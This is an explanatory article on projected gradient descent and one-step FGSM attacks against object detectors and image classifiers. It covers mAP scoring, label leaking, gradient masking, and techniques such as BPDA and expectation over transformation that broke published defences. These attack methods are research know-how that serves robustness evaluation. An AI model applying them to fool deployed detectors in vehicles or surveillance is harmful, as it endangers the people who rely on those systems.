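# Projected gradient descent attacks on object detectors, and whether one-step attacks can measure robustness

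## How detectors are scored and how gradient attacks work

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and lists the objects in it, each with a position and a label. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems rely on detectors. Like other image-recognition networks, detectors fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to make such inputs. It changes the image in many small steps and computes each step from the model's gradient, which measures how much the model's error would grow or shrink if each pixel changed a little. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead.

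Researchers run these attacks to measure robustness, meaning how much of its performance a model keeps under attack. A one-step test takes much less computation than a many-step test, but the two can give very different results for the same model. This is partly because of what a detector's score counts and partly because of how a gradient step behaves on a curved function.

### Boxes, classes and objectness

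For each candidate box, a detector predicts four numbers that set the box's position and size, and a score for each class. Some detectors also predict objectness, a score for whether the box contains any object. One example is the original YOLO detector, from *You Only Look Once* (2015), which divides the image into a grid. Each grid cell predicts several boxes, each with a confidence value that serves as its objectness score. The cell also predicts one set of class probabilities, which assume that it contains an object. A box's final score for a class is its confidence multiplied by the cell's probability for that class, so a box with confidence 0.8 in a cell that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 scores 0.72 as a dog. An attacker who wants the detector to miss the dog can lower either factor.

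Later designs often drop the separate objectness value. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector whose dense output covers 8,400 candidate positions per image, each with four box numbers and one score per class. Most of those candidates are background, and several usually land on the same object. After the network has run, non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the remaining boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeating with the next highest. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this step called Daedalus, which shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS deletes almost nothing and the output fills with false detections.

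A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. A one-stage detector, such as RetinaNet or the YOLO line, skips the proposals and predicts boxes and classes across the whole image in a single pass, which is faster. Transformer detectors began with DETR, introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR outputs a fixed-size set of predictions at once. Its training matches each true object to exactly one prediction and assigns the rest a "no object" class, so it doesn't need NMS. YOLO26, a one-stage detector, also has an output head that works without NMS, and it returns at most 300 detections. All these kinds of detector usually start with a backbone that extracts image features, which developers tend to take from a network pre-trained as a classifier.

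### AP50 and mAP

Scoring a detector starts with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that a predicted box and a true box share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the boxes don't overlap. If a true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A prediction is a true positive if its IoU exceeds a set threshold and its class is right. Otherwise it is a false positive.

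*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector on a whole test set with one number. For each class, the evaluator ranks all predicted boxes from highest to lowest confidence and goes down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

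Suppose a test set contains two dogs, and a detector returns three boxes: one on the first dog with score 0.9, one on a patch of grass with score 0.8, and one on the second dog with score 0.6. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and, after the mistake on the grass, two thirds at full recall, so AP is 0.83. If an attack raises the grass box's score to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the detector still finds both dogs, but AP falls to 0.67 because the false box now ranks first. A second box on the first dog would also count as a false positive, because under the matching rule in *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a survey robot, each true object can account for at most one true positive. Without NMS, duplicates would lower the AP of a detector that had found every object.

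The PASCAL VOC benchmark computes average precision at a single IoU threshold of 0.5, written AP50. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) explains that this threshold is deliberately low to allow for inaccuracies in the hand-drawn true boxes. The COCO benchmark averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and papers that use COCO often call this average simply AP or mAP. The displaced box from the earlier example passes at four of the ten thresholds and fails at six. An attack that only shifted every box by a fifth of its width would therefore leave AP50 unchanged but greatly reduce mAP. As a result, "average precision under attack" may refer to different kinds of damage in different papers.

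### Maximising a loss inside the ε-ball

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the truth. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so as to raise the loss. Winter and colleagues write the problem in the form that classifier research had already made standard:

maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

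Here x is the image, θ the fixed weights, y the correct answer and δ the perturbation. For a detector, y is a set of boxes and labels rather than the single label used for a classifier, and the loss L usually adds up errors in class, position and objectness. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that change. The permitted perturbations form the ε-ball, which is a cube because each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 1.2 million such values, too many to search the cube exhaustively, so attackers need a guide such as the gradient.

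The ball roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person as the original. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the usual test of robustness, adopted the ball as a natural choice and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later work.

An attacker who can compute the target's gradients has white-box access. Plain PGD requires this access. IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide page for a robustness-testing library that covers classifiers and detectors, specifies a fully differentiable model whose architecture and parameters the attacker knows. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the predictions, but can still run PGD on a substitute model and hope that the result transfers to the target. Winter and colleagues use "grey-box" for the cases in between, such as when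 the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have full white-box access to a deployed system, but evaluators assume it because they want to test the worst case. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, justifies its attacks with the same reason.

### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the image. If it is linear, a perturbation changes the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i and δᵢ is the change to it. Each term depends on its own pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The best δᵢ uses the whole budget and has the same sign as gᵢ. That gives the update rule:

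x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The symbol ∇L denotes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so it keeps the direction of each gradient component and discards its size. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by ε, however much or little it influences the loss.

Under the linear assumption, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is εmn for n pixel values with an average gradient size of m. This total grows with the number of pixel values, though no single value moves by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues offered this as the reason invisible changes can have large effects. They showed that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, meaning that no other perturbation inside the ball raises the loss more. Their logistic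 regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised it to 99%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how deep networks behave along straight lines through input space. It found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one, and presented this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM can still succeed as an attack, because any point in the ball where the model errs counts as a success, whether or not the loss is linear on the way there. But when the loss is curved, the corner FGSM picks is not guaranteed to be the worst one.

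### Many steps: BIM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to move a little, recompute the gradient, and move again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size. Clip puts any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original back on the edge of its interval, and also keeps it between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that makes ten steps. They chose the formula by rule of thumb, so that the attack could reach the edge of the ball at a manageable cost.

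PGD has nearly the same update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For the ε-ball, this means clipping each pixel value separately, so the loops of BIM and PGD perform the same computation. Mądry and colleagues point out that repeated FGSM is essentially projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss, which is why the method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss.

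PGD usually differs from BIM in starting from a random point x₀ in the ball around the clean image. A search that always starts at the clean image follows the same route each time, so repeating it doesn't help if that route ends on a minor peak. Different starting points can lead to different peaks, and the attacker keeps the best result. The term PGD is used loosely, though. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplest form of PGD that starts from the clean image, which is the same as BIM.

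The benefit of restarts depends on the shape of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had tightly clustered loss values, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods seldom find.

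### A loss with two inputs

A small example makes the difference between one step and many concrete. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, each free to move between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1, and let the loss be

L = a + 0.5b − 2ab

The clean image is at (0, 0), where L = 0. The gradient is 1 − 2b for a and 0.5 − 2a for b. At the clean image these are 1 and 0.5, both positive, so FGSM raises both inputs by the full budget, to (1, 1). If the loss were linear with that gradient, it would now be 1.5. But the term −2ab, which doesn't affect the gradient at the starting point, subtracts 2, so L is −0.5, which is lower than the loss on the clean image.

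PGD with α = 0.25, begun at the same point for a fair comparison, goes as follows.

| Step | (a, b) | Gradient for a, for b | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1, 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | 1, −1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (1, −0.25) | 1.5, −1.5 | 1.375 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | 2, −1.5 | 1.75 |
| 6 | (1, −0.75) | 2.5, −1.5 | 2.125 |
| 7 | (1, −1) | 3, −1.5 | 2.5 |

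The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM, but not as far. After that step, the gradient for b is zero, so the second step changes only a. At (0.5, 0.25) the gradient for b is negative, so b starts to decrease. From the fifth step on, each update would move a to 1.25, and the projection returns it to 1. The search ends at (1, −1) with L = 2.5, which is the true maximum. L is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so its highest point on the square must be at a corner, and the four corners have losses of −0.5, 2.5, 1.5 and −3.5.

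How well FGSM does depends on the size of the budget. From (0, 0), one step with budget ε changes this loss by 1.5ε − 2ε². When ε is below 0.25, FGSM finds the best point in the smaller square that the budget allows. Above 0.25 a different corner is better, and above 0.75 FGSM does worse than leaving the image alone. One step is the best possible attack when the loss is close to linear across the whole budget, but it can fail when the loss curves within it. Kurakin and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budgets, and larger budgets then made little difference until ε reached about 32, when the added noise was starting to make the pictures hard for people to recognise too. BIM produced better adversarial images at every budget below 48.

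On the same toy loss, taking many steps can also fail. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) states that iterative methods ensure a rise in the loss because each step is small, but this holds only if the steps are small enough. With α = 1, the search goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both gradients are negative, so the next step returns it to (0, 0). It alternates between those two points however many steps it takes, and the loss never rises above 0. The result also depends on the starting point. From (−0.5, 0.75), PGD with α = 0.25 reaches the corner (−1, 1) in two steps and stays there, at a loss of 1.5, because every permitted step from that corner lowers the loss. It would have to restart elsewhere to find the loss of 2.5.

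For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends that evaluators check their work by comparing the two kinds of attack. An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack, and if it does not, the iterative attack probably contains a mistake. The guide also suggests plotting the loss at every step and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not move fairly steadily in the attacker's favour.

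### What the extra steps cost

FGSM needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD with T steps needs about T of each, so a 20-step attack takes roughly twenty times as much computation, and restarts multiply that further. Doldo and colleagues note that the recommendation has long been at least 1,000 steps, and that running such an attack on the ImageNet test set takes as many passes as 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses only 20 steps, usually with ε = 8/255, on the grounds that earlier work found this sufficient, especially for ranking models against each other.

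Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve adversarially trained classifiers (models whose training included adversarial examples) with a step size α of ε/4, a quarter of the perturbation budget, and a ceiling of 1,000 steps. Among the images on which the attack succeeded, the median number of steps was two or three, depending on the model, so most attacks succeeded before any pixel had reached its limit. Yet they also report that some images withstand the attack for thousands of steps, and an evaluator cannot tell in advance which ones. Nearly all the computing time is spent on images for which the attack never succeeds.

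Some of that time is wasted, because PGD with a fixed step size often ends up in a loop on images where the attack fails. This is much like the toy search with α = 1, except that these loops lie on the boundary of the ball. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as it returns to a point it has already visited. On one ImageNet model, this cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million without changing the measured robust accuracy of 58.15%, but on two of the CIFAR-100 models it saved less than 2% of the steps.

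### Robustness scores as upper bounds

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation in the ball. Checking every perturbation is generally intractable, so researchers use attacks to search for ones that fool the model. Finding one proves that the model isn't robust on that image, but finding none doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed one. Suppose FGSM fools the model on 40 of 100 images. True robust accuracy is then at most 60%. If PGD fools it on those 40 and 15 others, true robust accuracy is at most 45%, so the 60% bound was correct but loose. A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound, but no attack can prove that the remaining images are safe. That requires separate certification methods, which Doldo and colleagues describe as computationally demanding for every prediction.

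The same argument applies to detectors, with mAP in place of accuracy. The mAP under any one attack is at least as high as the mAP under the worst perturbations in the ball. However, the attack maximises a loss that only approximately tracks the rankings and overlap thresholds that determine mAP, so the attack with the higher loss may not be the one with the lower mAP. An evaluator who runs several attacks should report the lowest mAP among them.

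IBM lists several ways a PGD test can go wrong. The attack may have too few steps to converge, or it may settle on a false optimum. The model's gradients may be uninformative, as in gradient masking, where they fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. The software may also return the last image it tried instead of the best one. All of these faults make the model look more robust than it is.

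## Classifiers that passed one-step tests and failed PGD

### Training on FGSM images

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM in 2014, they argued that neural networks have adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, whereas the usual guess at the time was that they are extremely non-linear. They reasoned that designers favour components that respond almost linearly to their inputs, because this makes networks easier to train, so deep networks should share the weakness of linear models. They took the success of FGSM as evidence, because if one step along a linear approximation fools a deep network, the network can't be very curved over that distance. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of one deep network to 89.4%.

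Earlier attacks needed a slow optimisation for every image, which made them impractical to repeat throughout training. FGSM was cheap enough, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), y)

Training on adversarial perturbations, recomputed from the current weights as training went on, reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered.

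The 17.9% came from the attack the network had trained on. FGSM images made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time, even though white-box access should help an attacker.

### An ImageNet model that resisted one step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16, because networks trained at a single budget became robust only to that budget. Their one-step attack differed from FGSM in its target. It moved the image towards the class that the model considered least likely, y_LL:

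x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, y_LL))

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for a wrong class. Kurakin and colleagues then tested the model on 50,000 validation images, with this attack, with an iterative version of it, and with BIM. On clean images the ordinary and adversarially trained models were both right about 78% of the time. Under attack their accuracies were:

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
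|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| BIM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

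The adversarially trained model looked almost fully robust in the one-step test but did poorly against both iterative attacks. Under BIM, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at every budget, with 23.5% accuracy at ε = 8. Ten steps towards the least likely class reduced its accuracy at ε = 8 to 3.0%, barely above the ordinary model's. Both attacks used the same step size and number of steps, so the difference between the two results comes entirely from the loss that each attack followed.

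Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, did not make the model more robust, and reduced its accuracy on clean images. They suggested that robustness might require much larger models. They also found that iterative examples transferred to other models less often than one-step examples, which they thought gave indirect protection against black-box attackers.

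### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained the model on FGSM images instead, the attack raised its accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% on FGSM images with ε = 8.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, which is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to recover the label from it. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it. The effect disappeared with attacks that ignore the true label and with iterative attacks, whose output is more varied. They also found label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network. At ε = 0.3, it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors that the attack caused, so nobody had noticed. They recommended computing the gradient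 with the label that the model predicts.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputed this account. It reported label leaking even when the attack never had the true labels, which a hidden signal about the label cannot easily explain. It proposed instead that one-step training changes the loss surface until a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss. As evidence, it reported that a correlation between gradients turned slightly negative for ε between about 1 and 3. The two-input loss in the previous section also behaves this way, since FGSM with a large enough budget ends at a lower loss than it started with.

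Whichever account is right, an attack that raises accuracy has failed as a test, because true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. An attack that lowers accuracy can also fail as a test. The model trained on the least likely class scored a plausible 74.5% under its one-step attack, three points below its clean accuracy, but had almost no defence against the iterative version.

### How training can weaken the attack

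Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained what had gone wrong. Adversarial training aims to find weights θ that make the worst-case loss small on average over the data:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at a single point, x_FGSM. A flexible enough network can make that loss small in two ways. It can become robust, so that no point in the ball has a high loss:

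L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L ≈ 0

Or its loss surface can bend so that the one-step attack ends up somewhere harmless, while high losses remain elsewhere in the ball:

L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. They compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

The formulas show only that a degenerate minimum exists, so Tramèr and colleagues looked for one in the ImageNet model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. They also compared the directions of the one-step and multi-step perturbations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.13 for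 the ordinary model and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model's gradients had not vanished, since their average size was larger, at 0.17 against 0.10, but they pointed in the wrong direction, which is a form of gradient masking.

Plots of the loss showed sharp bends very close to the clean image. Suppose the loss falls steadily from left to right, except for a small upward ripple exactly where the clean image sits. The gradient there points right, although the high losses lie to the left. An attacker who first moves a little in any direction can leave the ripple and see the true slope. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack that starts with a random step of size α and spends the rest of the budget on FGSM:

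x′ = x + α · sign(z), where z is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The attack still computes only one gradient. They tried the least-likely-class version on 10,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 and α = 8. The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images, 26.6% under the attack without the random step, and 64.8% with it. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%. They concluded that the model's local gradients were worse than random directions. That conclusion holds only for this model. On a second adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps reached 41.6% and the random-start attack reached 37.5%.

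One-step perturbations computed on any of four other models fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 between 35% and 36% of the time, more often than perturbations computed from its own gradients. A smaller version of this pattern had appeared in 2014. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model were also weak against models with no defence. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack itself weaker. If the model had only learned to recognise the attack's images, those images should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

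Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST using the one-step attack with a random start. The network correctly classified more than 90% of images perturbed by that attack, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 18.0%. A random start can therefore expose masking in a model trained without one, but can miss it in a model trained with one. Later researchers studied sudden collapses of this kind during training as "catastrophic overfitting". *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* proposed three penalty terms to improve one-step training and reported that models trained with them resisted both one-step and multi-step attacks.

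### CIFAR-10 networks under FGSM and PGD

Mądry and colleagues kept the same min–max problem but used a stronger attack, PGD, for the inner maximum. Their reason was Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, changing the weights to lower the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for a perturbation much weaker than the worst one. Its conditions don't hold exactly for real networks, because their losses have kinks and attacks find only approximate maxima, so the case for PGD training rested on experiments.

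They trained CIFAR-10 networks on clean images, on FGSM images and on PGD images, with ε = 8 throughout. The PGD attack in training took seven steps of size 2 from a random start. They then measured the accuracy of each network on all 10,000 test images. These are the results for the larger of their two architectures:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
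|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network is by far the most robust of the three under FGSM but the worst under PGD, where it misclassifies every test image and the ordinary network still gets a few right. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have chosen the wrong network and believed that the attack improved its accuracy. Label leaking also occurs here, since the network's accuracy under FGSM (95.1%) is well above its clean accuracy (90.3%). The random start that had exposed the ImageNet model made almost no difference. A smaller network gave the same ordering, with 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD after FGSM training.

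A one-step attack gives a tolerable estimate of the PGD-trained network's robustness. FGSM overstates the network's accuracy by about ten points compared with 20-step PGD, and accuracy falls by only four points when PGD goes from seven steps to 20. The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD is much smaller than for the other two networks, but evaluators can't know in advance which kind of network they are testing.

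PGD training also succeeded where the attempt on ImageNet had failed. Mądry and colleagues attributed much of this to network size. Very small MNIST networks trained against PGD always predicted the same class, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. The datasets were also far smaller than ImageNet, which made the training time manageable. Training against k steps of PGD takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training, so their seven-step attack made it eight times as long.

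Mądry and colleagues used an older result to show how badly FGSM can overestimate robustness. A 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell identical images apart. The true robust accuracy therefore had to be far lower, and FGSM had missed an attack that needs no gradient. Mądry and colleagues add that when ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

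### Does PGD stand for every gradient attack?

A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient, as FGSM, BIM and PGD do. If the conjecture that Mądry and colleagues drew from their restart experiment is right, a network robust to PGD should be robust to all such attacks. The peaks in that experiment lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, in nearly perpendicular directions, and the loss dipped between them. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that if so many separate peaks have nearly the same height, another gradient method will probably end on a peak of that height too. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses first-order methods, they considered first-order attackers a reasonable class to defend against. They compared this restriction to the assumption in cryptography that attackers have limited computing power.

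The argument is based on an observation about local maxima, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theory offers no guarantee, because the loss has many peaks. They call PGD the "optimal" first-order adversary in one version of the paper but only "reliable" in another.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to sample the peaks, so the isolated high peaks they could not rule out would rarely appear in the sample. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ball around it has 2 to the power of 3,072 corners, and 100,000 restarts can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Their published plots show the final losses for five images from each dataset, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

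Similar losses also don't guarantee the same accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the PGD-trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD, 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Adding restarts lowered accuracy more than adding steps. An attack succeeds on an image if any restart succeeds, so small differences in the final loss can determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified.

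Mądry's group also let outsiders test the claim by publishing the weights of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network in December 2017 and inviting white-box attacks on it. The leaderboard on their page, *cifar10 challenge*, lists the network's accuracy as 55.55% under FGSM, 47.04% under 20-step PGD and 45.21% under PGD with ten restarts. The best other attack, from August 2018, lowered it to 44.71%, so eight months of public competition improved on restarted PGD by half a percentage point. This is good support for the conjecture on that network, but it had been trained against PGD, and the result doesn't apply to defences built in other ways. Tests with the later AutoAttack suite showed that PGD had overstated the robustness of some defences.

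By April 2018, PGD with a random start was the benchmark for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) noted that two re-examinations of published defences had found a significant gain in robustness only in those based on adversarial training. Adversarial training has since improved. Several 2024 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses stronger attacks, reach nearly 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD.

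### Curvature and masking

One-step attacks failed in these experiments for two different reasons. The first is ordinary curvature, which affected the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. That network was not trained against any attack, yet its accuracy was 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that a clean image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces, so the gradient at the clean image no longer applies at the FGSM version. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that adversarial perturbations aligned less with the clean image's gradient as the perturbation budget grew, and that some pointed against it. FGSM therefore underestimates the damage in this case, but it still shows that the network is weak.

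Masking is worse because it can reverse a test's conclusion. Transferred images help to tell the two apart. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM images made on an ordinary network reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, while images made with its own gradients left it at 95.1%. An attacker without access to the model therefore did 41 points better than one with full access. The PGD-trained network showed the normal order, with 85.6% accuracy on transferred images and 56.1% on images made with its own gradients.

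The loss is also distorted near the data in ordinary networks, though much less than after one-step training. Images made with an independently trained copy reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 21.3%, also below the 32.7% from images made with its own gradients. A random first step strengthened FGSM against that network too, and Tramèr and colleagues saw the same in every ordinary ImageNet model they tried. They took this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the data, even without adversarial training.

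Reducing the masking doesn't make a network robust either. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model partly on perturbations from other, fixed networks, so that the model can't weaken them. For Inception v3, the one-step attack then reached 13% or 18% of the best loss found, depending on which networks supplied the perturbations, close to the 19% it reached on an ordinary model. The worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, but error rates under white-box iterative attacks stayed about as high as before.

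Extra steps overcame both problems in the CIFAR-10 networks, where seven steps reduced the accuracy of the FGSM-trained models to zero. Extra steps help only if the gradients become informative somewhere along the path. If the gradients are misleading throughout the perturbation ball, a thousand steps may find no more adversarial examples than one step does.

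## When PGD itself overstated robustness

Many published defences had gradients of this kind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not mathematically proved. Iterative attacks were already a standard test, and these defences appeared to withstand them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence, whereas the FGSM-trained networks had learned theirs during training. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially.

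### How the seven defences hid their gradients

Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Its inventors attacked it with a version of PGD adapted to such codes and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, about 8/255. Accuracy rose to 80% when they also trained the network against that attack. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the network but replaced it with a similar smooth function when they computed the gradient. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy to 0% without the adversarial training and 30% with it. PGD training without the encoding gives higher accuracy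 than that 30%, because the encoded network had trained against a weak attack.

Other defences use randomness. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random neurons each time the network runs, so a single gradient reflects only one random selection. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues combined ten gradients at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation, and accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking many more random patterns together was computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation reduced the accuracy to 0.0%.

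PixelDefend runs each image through a long generative computation, meant to remove any perturbation, before classifying it. Gradients tend to vanish or explode when propagated back through such a long computation. BPDA avoids this problem by treating the clean-up step as if it returned its input unchanged, and it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. BPDA was only partly successful against Defense-GAN, which works in a similar way. It fooled that defense 45% of the time.

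Both defences that held were forms of adversarial training: the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, and a variant whose inventors had claimed much less robustness. The attacks that broke the rest mostly used ordinary PGD or a close relative, with 100 to 10,000 steps. They succeeded because Athalye and colleagues changed the gradient that the attacks followed.

Athalye and colleagues also list results that should make an evaluator suspicious, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Random sampling, even of 100,000 points in the ball, should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Allowing larger perturbations should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit it should succeed on every image. In the thermometer paper, a black-box attack using images made on a different network reduced the adversarially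 trained model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case.

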